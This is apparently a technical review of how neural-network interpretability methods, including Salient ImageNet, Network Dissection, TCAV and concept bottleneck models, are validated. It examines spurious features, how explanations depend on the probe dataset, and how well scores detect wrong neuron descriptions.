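To test concept generality, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of a class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class. They showed workers the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked of these images, all with heatmaps, and asked whether both sets focused on the same visual attribute. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most of the five workers said yes. If the attribute is the same at both ends of the range, it is probably the same in between, so a label based on five images can cover all 65.

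The step from the ends to the middle is reasonable, but the 95% is weaker evidence than it seems because the test is easy to pass. All the images show the same class, and photographs of ducks tend to look alike, with a bird in the middle and water around it, so two sets of heatmaps can appear to agree. Singla and Feizi also rescale every heatmap so that its strongest point has the value 1, which puts a bright red patch even on photographs where the unit hardly responds. A useful control would have paired heatmaps from two different units of the same class to measure how often workers still say "same". The study describes no such control, and it did not run the check on the 1,000 core features.

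Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended this work in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* and fixed some of this. They labelled the top five units for the other 768 classes, bringing the total to 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs. At least one of the five features was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. They named the enlarged dataset Salient ImageNet-1M.

The Salient ImageNet check covered all 5,000 class-feature pairs, using the top 260 images for each, a fifth of the class. For each pair, workers saw the five of these images with the lowest activation and ten random others, arranged by activation in three panels. They first flagged any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel, then judged whether the three panels focused on the same attribute. The pass rate was 95.26%.

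| Check | Images covered per pair | Core features that passed | Spurious features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 65 | not checked | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Singla and colleagues | 260 | 4,216 of 4,370 (96.48%) | 547 of 630 (86.83%) |

The two overall rates are almost identical, but the first covers only spurious features, and for those the rate fell from 95% to about 87%. The second study changed the range of images, the questions and the set of classes at once, so it can't show which change caused the drop. The wider range of images is a likely cause. Nearly every photograph labelled "drake" contains a duck, but not all of them contain water, and by the 260th image the unit may be responding to something else. Singla and colleagues say a majority of the five workers had to agree for a pass, whereas Wang and colleagues, who report the same 4,763 passes, say at least four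 had to.

Neither check covers the other 80% of the class, where activations are lower but can still affect predictions. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the units of a standard ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on its predictions for the ImageNet validation images. On average, the 2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for about 10% of its total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. One unit in the last group of layers responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. These percentages are for images of all classes together and for a network without adversarial training, so they don't apply directly to Salient ImageNet. But a unit like this could pass the workers' check twice, once as "snow" in a skiing class and once as "dog" in a class of dogs.

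### The same unit in another class

A check within one class can't detect that kind of double meaning, and many of the labelled units matter to several classes. Singla and colleagues show a unit, probably responding to mountains, that is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for another class. If the mountain unit does respond to mountains in all of these classes, its meaning holds well beyond the images used to name it, and only the relation between mountains and the labelled object changes.

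Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) offer a less favourable explanation in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. With only 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, some units get a core label for one class and a spurious label for another "even though the images are quite different". Each explanation probably applies to some units, but the crowd studies don't show how many because they never put images from two classes side by side.

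A method from *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests a unit's proposed name on images from outside the original collection. It generates new images of the named concept and measures how consistently they activate the unit above a threshold, set at the top 1% of its activations. A "mountain" unit would have to respond to mountains even when the image contains no ibex. This is a harder test than comparing heatmaps within a class, but it can only show that mountains activate the unit, not that other things don't. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) describes a unit that responds to the edges of volleyball nets and apparently also to other grid-like textures. If that unit were named "volleyball net", generated images of nets would not show that the name is too narrow.

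### Noise in the marked regions

Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps to test other networks. A heatmap $m$ has values between 0 and 1, and it controls how much random noise $z$ each part of the image $x$ receives:

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\sigma$ sets the overall strength of the noise. It is usually 0.25, which leaves the content recognisable. If noise in a region lowers a network's accuracy, the network was using that region. Singla and Feizi chose noise rather than black patches because ordinary networks have not trained on images with black patches, so a drop in accuracy might only reflect the unfamiliar input.

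The clearest example in Salient ImageNet is the class "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Adding noise to the region of any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points (27 of the 65 images). Adding noise to the region of any one core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points (three images). The network apparently recognises drakes largely by their surroundings.

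Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with similar average amounts of noise for core and spurious features and found similar trends. This makes it less likely that the results arise only because water fills more of the picture than a duck's head and so receives more noise. It is harder to rule out that noise meant for the water partly lands on the duck, because the heatmaps are blurry, and Singla and colleagues later showed a spurious one that also covered much of the object.

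Drake is an extreme case, but not the only one. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise in the region of some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in the region of some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it compares the spurious feature where noise did the most damage with the core feature where it did the least.

To compare whole networks, Singla and Feizi defined core accuracy as accuracy with noise in the spurious regions, so that the network has to rely on the core ones. Spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise in the core regions. For four standard networks, noise in either type of region lowered accuracy by similar amounts at every noise strength, so Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks don't distinguish between core and spurious regions.

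The conclusion didn't survive the extension. Singla and colleagues pointed out that the two accuracies came from different sets of images, that the spurious heatmaps were less reliable, and that core and spurious regions could overlap. They switched to a single set of images, enlarged the core heatmaps to cover more of the object and treated everything outside them as spurious. They also introduced relative core sensitivity (RCS), which divides the gap between core accuracy $C$ and spurious accuracy $S$ by the largest gap possible for a network with the same average accuracy:

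$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{C - S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{C+S}{2}$$

An RCS of zero means that noise on the object and noise around it reduce accuracy equally. A ResNet-50 trained for the study had a core accuracy of 52% and a spurious accuracy of 12%, which average 32%. With that average, the largest possible gap is 64 points. The actual gap is 40, so the RCS is about 0.62, and this network clearly relied more on the object than on its surroundings. Across 42 pretrained networks, the average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches.

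Wang and colleagues, from the same research group, later rejected the noise test. They argued that noisy images are unnatural and that the results depend too much on the strength of the noise. Networks also differ in their resistance to noise, partly because the training of some newer ones, especially transformers, includes noisy images. This casts doubt on the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks, although RCS was meant to correct for such differences.

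### One network standing in for others

The labelled units belong to the robust ResNet-50, but the drake result is about a standard one. This is a limited problem, because the robust network's unit is only used to locate the water. Adding noise to that region then tests directly whether the standard network uses it, even if the standard network has no water unit of its own. But the method can only test regions that the robust network's units mark, and it doesn't show how the standard network represents water internally.

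Wang and colleagues tested how well the findings transfer without altering any images. For each class with a spurious feature, they ranked the validation images by how strongly the spurious units responded, then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images. All 89 networks they tested were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate when the spurious features were weak or absent. The networks also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between networks. Wang and colleagues concluded that spurious features depend more on the training data than on the network or the training method.

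This is good evidence that the robust network's units pick out something that affects other networks' accuracy. It is less certain that the spurious feature itself causes the gap, because a photograph of an otter on land may be unusual in other ways. In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was reversed. For "car wheel", where the spurious feature is the body of the car, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images with the strongest response. Many such images show several objects, and the label may not match the most prominent one.

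Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that show a spurious feature but no object of the class, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Their own robust network and three standard ones all classified such pictures as "hummingbird". They built a benchmark from 100 such features, with 75 photographs of each. It measures how often a network gives the class a higher probability for a real example than for a photograph of the spurious feature alone. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

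The robust network used for Salient ImageNet scored 0.651. Two standard networks trained on the same 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt-L and VOLO-D5, scored 0.803 and 0.882. The benchmark is biased towards failure because it only included photographs that at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified. Even so, the standard networks share the weakness to a lesser degree, so the robust network is a better guide to which features are spurious than to how heavily other networks rely on them. Adversarial training may be partly responsible for the robust network's greater weakness. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features, and Singla and colleagues found that it lowered the RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38.

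Salient ImageNet missed the bird feeder and the graffiti on freight cars. The robust network relied on both, so the problem was how the units were chosen. Singla and Feizi ranked units by their average contribution within a class, and a feature absent from most of the class adds little to that average. Neuhaus and colleagues estimate that a feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and the five top units for "hummingbird" all responded to similar images. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for combinations of units whose contribution varied most within the class, and one of these corresponded to the feeder. A unit's name can therefore hold on new images while the explanation as a whole fails at feature isolation, because it leaves out something the network relies on.

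Two papers from 2025 show that findings from one network do not always carry over to another. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* reports a concept for the class "volleyball" that exists in a ResNet-50 but not in the smaller ResNet-18. *SpurLens* examined five models that take both images and text, and looked for the spurious feature with the largest effect on each of 100 ImageNet classes. For "tench", a fish, the strongest was a net in one model, a dock in another, a fishing rod in a third and reeds in the remaining two. For "agama", a lizard, it was rocks or stones in all five. Wang and colleagues' conclusion about training data would predict some disagreement among these five models, because they did not all learn from one shared training set, unlike most of the networks in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

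*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) does without a stand-in. It scores the last-layer units of a standard ResNet-50 by how closely they match lists of valid and spurious concepts for 26 ImageNet classes. For "ox", it then compares the network's logits on real test images with its logits on generated images of the spurious concepts. The logits separated the two groups less well when the generated images combined several spurious concepts, so the unit scores helped reveal a weakness in the network under study.

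Other recent methods replace the crowd workers with automatic labeling. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a change to a generated image affects a task-relevant or a spurious feature. *LINE* (2026), which names units automatically, uses the top five units of six Salient ImageNet classes as a test case, three with mainly core features and three with heavily spurious ones. Automatic labels are cheaper and would make it practical to look beyond five units per class. But they would hide disagreements like the three-to-two vote on the ibex unless the method reports how uncertain each label is.

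## Whether a concept explanation survives a change of probe dataset

In Salient ImageNet, workers named units by looking at heatmaps. Other methods take names from the labels in a probe dataset, so they can name thousands of units without anyone inspecting each one. But a unit's name, or a concept's importance, may depend on which labelled images the researcher used. If it does, the explanation partly describes those images rather than the network.

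### Three ways to use labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measure how well each unit outlines a concept. Their probe dataset, Broden, merges five labelled collections and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each unit $k$, they find the activation level that only 0.5% of positions exceed across the dataset. The region of an image above that level is the unit's mask $M_k$, which they compare with the region $L_c$ labelled as concept $c$:

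$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest ratio, if that ratio is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of the same size pass it once about 8% of each overlaps the other.

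Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the names given to units in a network trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for simple patterns. The method, in their words, "works only as well as the underlying data set", because a unit that responds to something Broden doesn't label can't get the right name.

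Naming single units seems sensible. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of that last layer, so that each new axis mixed many units, the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. But a concept may still need several units, and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) uses a direction in activation space instead.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by a set of example images, such as photographs of striped things. The concept vector $v$ comes from the boundary between the activations of these images and those of random images. With $h$ and $g$ again as the parts of the network below and above the layer, the sensitivity of the class's logit to the concept is

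$$s(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

This is the same kind of slope that Leino and colleagues called influence, but along a direction instead of for one unit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X$ on which the slope is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : s(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

An invented example has five photographs of zebras and a layer with two units. One set of striped images gives the vector $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and another gives $w = (0.6, -0.8)$.

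| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Sensitivity along $v$ | Sensitivity along $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

A random direction would score about 0.5 on average, so the score for $v$ suggests that stripes matter to "zebra", and the score for $w$ is weaker evidence. The score counts only signs, so the 0.2 on the second photograph counts as much as the 2.2 on the first. The two vectors are at right angles but give the same sign on four of the five photographs, so very different vectors can have fairly similar scores.

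A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the network. One layer outputs a value for each concept, and the class scores depend only on those values. Training that layer normally requires concept labels on every training image. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models avoid this expense, as Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) explain in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They start from a trained network and learn a TCAV-style vector $v_j$ for each concept from around a hundred images with the concept and a hundred without. The value of the concept in a new image is $u_j = v_j \cdot z$, where $z$ is the image's activations, and a newly trained linear layer turns the values into class scores:

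$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j \theta_{jk}\,u_j + b_k$$

The new last layer's score for class $k$ breaks down exactly into terms $\theta_{jk}u_j$, each of which is one concept's contribution. But whether $u_j$ measures the concept it is named after depends on those two hundred images.

### One network, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the network fixed and changed the labelled images. They examined four methods: Network Dissection, TCAV, the original concept bottleneck model, and Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder. They changed the probe dataset for Network Dissection, TCAV and a simple baseline. The baseline is a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the concepts labelled in each image, with a penalty that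 favours short lists of concepts.

The network was a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, so the results are not about ImageNet classes. The two probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden, and many researchers would have treated them as interchangeable. These are some of the baseline's explanations, with the most heavily weighted concepts for each scene:

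| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

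Ramaswamy and colleagues show ten randomly selected scenes. For seven of them, the two explanations share exactly one concept. The explanations for the hockey arena share none, nor do those for the legislative chamber. The explanations for the hardware store share two if "shelf" and "shelves" count as the same concept.

Differences in the datasets' content explain some of this. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A regression can also use only the labels it is given. "Plaything, road" is probably the best explanation available for a hockey arena with Pascal's labels, but we learn almost nothing from it about what the network detects.

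Ramaswamy and colleagues compared 123 Network Dissection units that passed the threshold on both ADE20k and Pascal, and found that 60 got very different names (69 in the supplement). Unit 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and unit 257 was named "tent" and "bus". The longer list in the supplement also includes milder changes, such as "car" to "bus" and "sea" to "boat".

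Each of these units may respond to two concepts, with each dataset revealing only one of them. The supplement tests this by scoring each unit on both names in both datasets, and only 7 of the 69 units respond strongly enough to both concepts. That count may be too low, because "bus" and "airplane" always score exactly zero on ADE20k, which labels these things "autobus" and "plane". A zero may therefore mean that the dataset uses a different word.

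The TCAV vectors differed even more. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned one vector from each dataset and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The mean similarity was 0.087, with a high of 0.267 for "ceiling" and a low of −0.024 for "rock". Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the two vectors for a concept had little in common. Yet each vector was good at detecting its concept in the dataset it was learned from. Given one image with the concept and one without, the ADE20k vectors ranked the image with the concept higher 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal vectors 88%.

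This is strong evidence that the vectors depend on the probe dataset, but weaker evidence about the explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores, and vectors at right angles can give similar scores, as the zebra example shows. They also don't report how similar two vectors would be if both came from different halves of ADE20k, so some of the gap may be ordinary sampling noise. It would also help to know whether the ADE20k vector for "rock" can find rocks in Pascal, because if it can, the two vectors are different ways to detect the same thing.

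### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then classifies the room as a bathroom. This makes little sense if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are harder to recognise than classes by training linear classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of an ImageNet network. They scored concepts and classes by normalised average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks the right images above the rest and corrects for how common each label is.

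The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. The gap was wider on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with labelled attributes, where the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. For all ten scenes checked, IBD's explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

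Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That seems too strict. The network learned its classes through full training, whereas the concept classifiers were linear and some had few labelled examples (Broden includes concepts with as few as ten images). A low score may therefore reflect a shortage of labels. A network could also use a toilet as weak evidence for a class even if it often misses toilets. The result is still a good reason to distrust an explanation based on "screen door".

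### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection uses all 1,197 of Broden's concepts and IBD uses 660. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to find out how many concepts a person can handle. Some participants saw an image and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts it contained. An explanation then converted their marks into scores for four classes, and the class with the highest score was the predicted network answer. Another group saw ten example images per class and no concepts.

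| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised, of those present | Network's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them. Their predictions hardly changed and were barely better than those of people who had only seen examples. The standard deviations were between 22 and 30 percentage points with 25 to 50 people per group, so a gap of four or five points is weak evidence of a difference. The task was also easier than real use, because it included only images for which marking every concept correctly would have led to the right answer.

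Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts. The accuracy figures don't show a limit there, so the recommendation is based mostly on participants' preferences. Of the participants, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

### When two concepts usually appear together

A detector can learn to respond to whatever usually appears with a concept. If every photograph of a bed in the probe dataset has a dog on the bed, training on those photographs cannot establish whether the label "bed" refers to the bed or the dog. A detector that responds to the dog will score well on other photographs from the same dataset but fail on a dataset without dogs. Two probe datasets in which the same concept appears with different things will therefore tend to give different concept vectors.

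Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, using concept bottleneck models, which learn directly from concept labels. When they edited the bill out of a bird photograph, a model trained on CUB still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still predicted two of these three attributes with high confidence when they removed the whole head. On photographs of German speed limit signs, removing the "1" barely changed the predictions for "number 1" and "number 2", but removing the "2" changed both.

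For a controlled test, they generated 10,000 images with two to four solid shapes each, and varied how often a torus (a ring) appeared together with an icosphere (a ball made of flat faces). They measured each detector's accuracy on new images where the shapes appeared independently. The torus detector was unaffected. The icosphere detector got worse once the correlation between the two shapes reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere.

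Accuracy also fell on shapes that were not correlated with anything. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2%. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders share features, and that the network did not learn these because training did not require it to recognise cubes. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 percentage points.

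An ordinary test set does not reveal this, because its concepts are correlated in the same way as in the training set. Heidemann and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy on images that contain both or neither of two concepts with accuracy on images that contain just one. On CUB, accuracy on the images with just one concept was lower for highly correlated pairs. The comparison needs images that break the correlation, and these can be very rare. Only 18 of the 903 concept pairs in the traffic sign data had enough of these images.

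Giving such images more weight in training also helps, but only partly. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy on icospheres from 71.9% to 80.6%, but that test had a single correlated pair, and real datasets have many.

### Is the concept in the picture, and where does its map point?

Aysel and colleagues built a benchmark to test this concern in post-hoc concept bottleneck models. They used CUB because it records which of 112 attributes each bird has and where its body parts are. Their concept existence metric ranks concepts by their contribution to the predicted class and measures the share of the top concepts that are present in the image. For correctly classified birds, the most important concept was present 55.4% of the time. Over the whole test set the figure was 49.3%, and for the top five concepts it was 41.2%. In one image of an American redstart, the concept that contributed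 most to the classification was "white throat", but the bird's throat was black.

The metric may be too strict, though. If a concept has a negative value and a negative weight, their product is positive, so the absence of a white throat can count in favour of "redstart". The metric scores this as an error, even though the argument would be reasonable and only badly presented. The results hint that this happened. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of images, so the vectors were apparently better at measuring the attributes than the 49.3% suggests. In either case, a reader who sees "white throat" at the top of a list will be misled.

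For the concept location metric, Aysel and colleagues weight the last feature maps by the concept vector to make a heatmap, then check whether its strongest region contains the centre of the correct body part.

| Size of the region | Contains the body part | Expected from a random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 of the image | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 of the image | 59.0% | 50% |

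The last column is simple arithmetic and assumes that the body part could be anywhere in the photograph. Since a bird usually fills the middle, a map that only found the bird should beat it easily. Many of the maps covered the whole bird, and one for "blue crown" pointed to the leg. These maps fail at feature isolation as well as naming. Aysel and colleagues attribute the failures to the natural correlation between concepts. They describe the metrics as sanity checks that don't measure how useful an explanation is, and they expect a bottleneck trained with labels on every image to do better.

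### What better testing and better images can fix

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore learn each concept's vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, using a new batch of random images each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

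The test protects against meaningless vectors, but it can't detect vectors that represent the wrong concept, because the concept images stay the same in every run. If all the striped examples are also furry, all 500 vectors will mix stripes with fur and the concept will pass. With 500 runs, even a departure from 0.5 that is too small to matter can be statistically significant.

An experiment with a known answer gives better evidence for TCAV. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in the picture. The captions were wrong more often for some networks than for others. They measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see how much each network relied on the objects, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cucumbers, the object's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy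 without captions. But the concept images for the objects were the classes' own images, so the experiment didn't test a change of probe dataset.

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note that one run of TCAV may give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5 only because the random images differ. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, so using more of them makes the vector more stable. Their experiments on images, text and tables agree with this result. The TCAV score can still be unstable if a class contains images with a sensitivity of zero, because a tiny change in the vector can determine whether each of them counts as positive. Averaging over several runs reduces the variance of the score.

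Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept images fixed in their analysis, and the vector converges to a limit that depends on those images. Adding random images therefore makes the vector more precise for one probe dataset, but another probe dataset can have a different limit. They say the choice of probe dataset is a separate problem from the one they address. They also list other weaknesses that researchers have found: a concept's vector can change with the layer, related concepts and the concept's position in the image. One remedy they mention, from Pahde and colleagues (2025), makes the vector less sensitive to noise by replacing the separating boundary with the direction that best tracks how strongly the concept is present.

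The most direct response to the findings of Ramaswamy and colleagues is to follow their advice and choose a probe dataset that resembles the training data. The supplement to their paper includes a possible measure of this resemblance. They retrained the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce its original predictions, and took the accuracy as an upper limit on how well any explanation based on those images could account for the predictions. The accuracy was 63.7% for Pascal, 75.7% for ADE20k, and 89.3% for a concept bottleneck model trained on CUB and probed with CUB's test images.

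This advice would rule out using Pascal to explain hockey arenas. It is hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels, and it does not address correlated concepts. Aysel and colleagues took both their network and their concepts from CUB, so the two matched closely, but the maps still missed the body parts. If blue foreheads and blue crowns occur together in the training data, they will also occur together in a matching probe dataset. Separating them requires images that show one without the other, which the training data may not contain.

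Image generators could in principle supply such images for any concept. (Methods that discover concepts automatically also avoid the need for labels, but someone then has to name what they find.) In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested generated images of 41 concepts on four ImageNet networks. The average cosine similarity between vectors from real and generated images was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator. For "cloister" it ranged from 0.39 to 0.89. These figures are much higher than the 0.087 for ADE20k and Pascal, but the two studies are not comparable, because Astolfi and colleagues computed each vector by subtracting the average activation of random images from that of the concept images. They used the same random images for both vectors, which raises the similarity.

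They also used a generator to edit each concept out of photographs where it mattered, such as the grass around a golf ball. The concept's importance fell by 0.031 on average with vectors from real images, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. The generated images of a concept also varied less than the real ones, so for now they are a poor source of the variety a better probe dataset would need.

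## Whether one unit stands for one concept

A better probe dataset can improve a unit's name, but it can't help if the unit doesn't stand for a single concept. For the ResNet-50 unit that responded to both skiing scenes and dogs, either name alone would be misleading. To find out how common such units are, researchers need a score for how well a description fits a unit, but many existing scores can't be used to detect units that respond to more than one concept.

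### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a description as a prediction that the unit will be active on images that fit the description and inactive on all others. Recall is the fraction of images activating the unit that also fit the description, and precision is the fraction of images fitting the description that also activate the unit. IoU is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. Network Dissection applies IoU to image regions instead of whole images.

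One example is a unit that activates only on pets. The probe dataset has six images, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because everything that activates the unit is an animal, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because every dog and cat activates it. Of the three measures, IoU is the only one on which "pet" alone gets the top score.

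Perhaps the most common way to check a unit's name is to show people the images that activate it most and ask whether the name fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, so it can't reveal that a name is too broad. If a unit responds only to flying birds, people will accept "bird" because they never see the perched birds that leave the unit inactive. The workers who labelled Salient ImageNet also saw only strongly activating images.

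Precision has the opposite weakness. It does not penalize descriptions that are too narrow, so it can miss units that respond to more than one concept. If a unit responds to both snow and dogs, the description "snow" is too narrow, but its precision can still be perfect because every snowy picture activates the unit.

### Which scores notice a wrong description

Oikarinen and colleagues used the two errors to test the scores themselves. Each test starts with a unit's correct description and the list of images that fit it. The Missing Labels Test removes each image from the list with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random images until the list is about twice as long, which imitates one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on idealised units that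 match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units every time.

Only five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. These are some of the results on real units:

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% of units | 0.0% | no |
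| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

Most failures occur on units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 5 of 10,000 images, and a description fits those 5 and 5 others. The description is wrong half the time it applies, and its IoU is 0.5. But its accuracy is 99.95%, because the unit is also inactive on the 9,990 images it doesn't fit. On units that were active on more than a tenth of the images, every score except recall passed the Extra Labels Test.

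The same problem affects a popular way to reduce labelling, which is to compute the correlation on a sample that is half strongly activating images and half random ones. If the concept is rare, this sample leaves out most of the images that a broad description wrongly includes, so the correlation hardly changes.

Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the correct concept with a real broader category instead of random labels, which only crudely imitate a bad description. They also tested the scores on units with a known function, mainly the output units of a classifier, each of which stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU and F1 each reached 0.81, and recall reached 0.67. Correlation may have an advantage because it uses activation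 strength and needs no threshold. Output units are an easy case, though, because training forces each one to represent a single class, a constraint that hidden units don't have.

### Testing a name on generated images

The generated-image test from *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* requires no labelling. It measures the activation rate, which is the share of a concept's generated images that strongly activate the unit. For unit 162 of a ResNet-18, the images with the highest activations suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 98% for the coat and 26% for the beards, so the test rejected "small round beards", which had looked plausible on real photographs.

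On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average activation rate of the method's names was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that names units with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. But the 86.3% excludes names with below-average rates, which the new method discards. Without that step, its average was 72.9%. The method also skips units without a clear preference, and it sorts the images that activate a unit most strongly into clusters so that each cluster can have its own names. With all three steps switched off, the average was 45.6%, lower than CLIP-Dissect's. Much of the improvement therefore comes from leaving some units unnamed, which is useful but different from finding better names.

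The activation rate is also a form of precision, so "dog" would pass as a description of the pet unit. Oikarinen and colleagues see this as a general limitation of tests on generated images, which favour descriptions that are too specific.

A low rate doesn't always mean the name is wrong, either. The average rate was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite photographs and 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated aerial views differed visibly from the real ones in perspective and texture.

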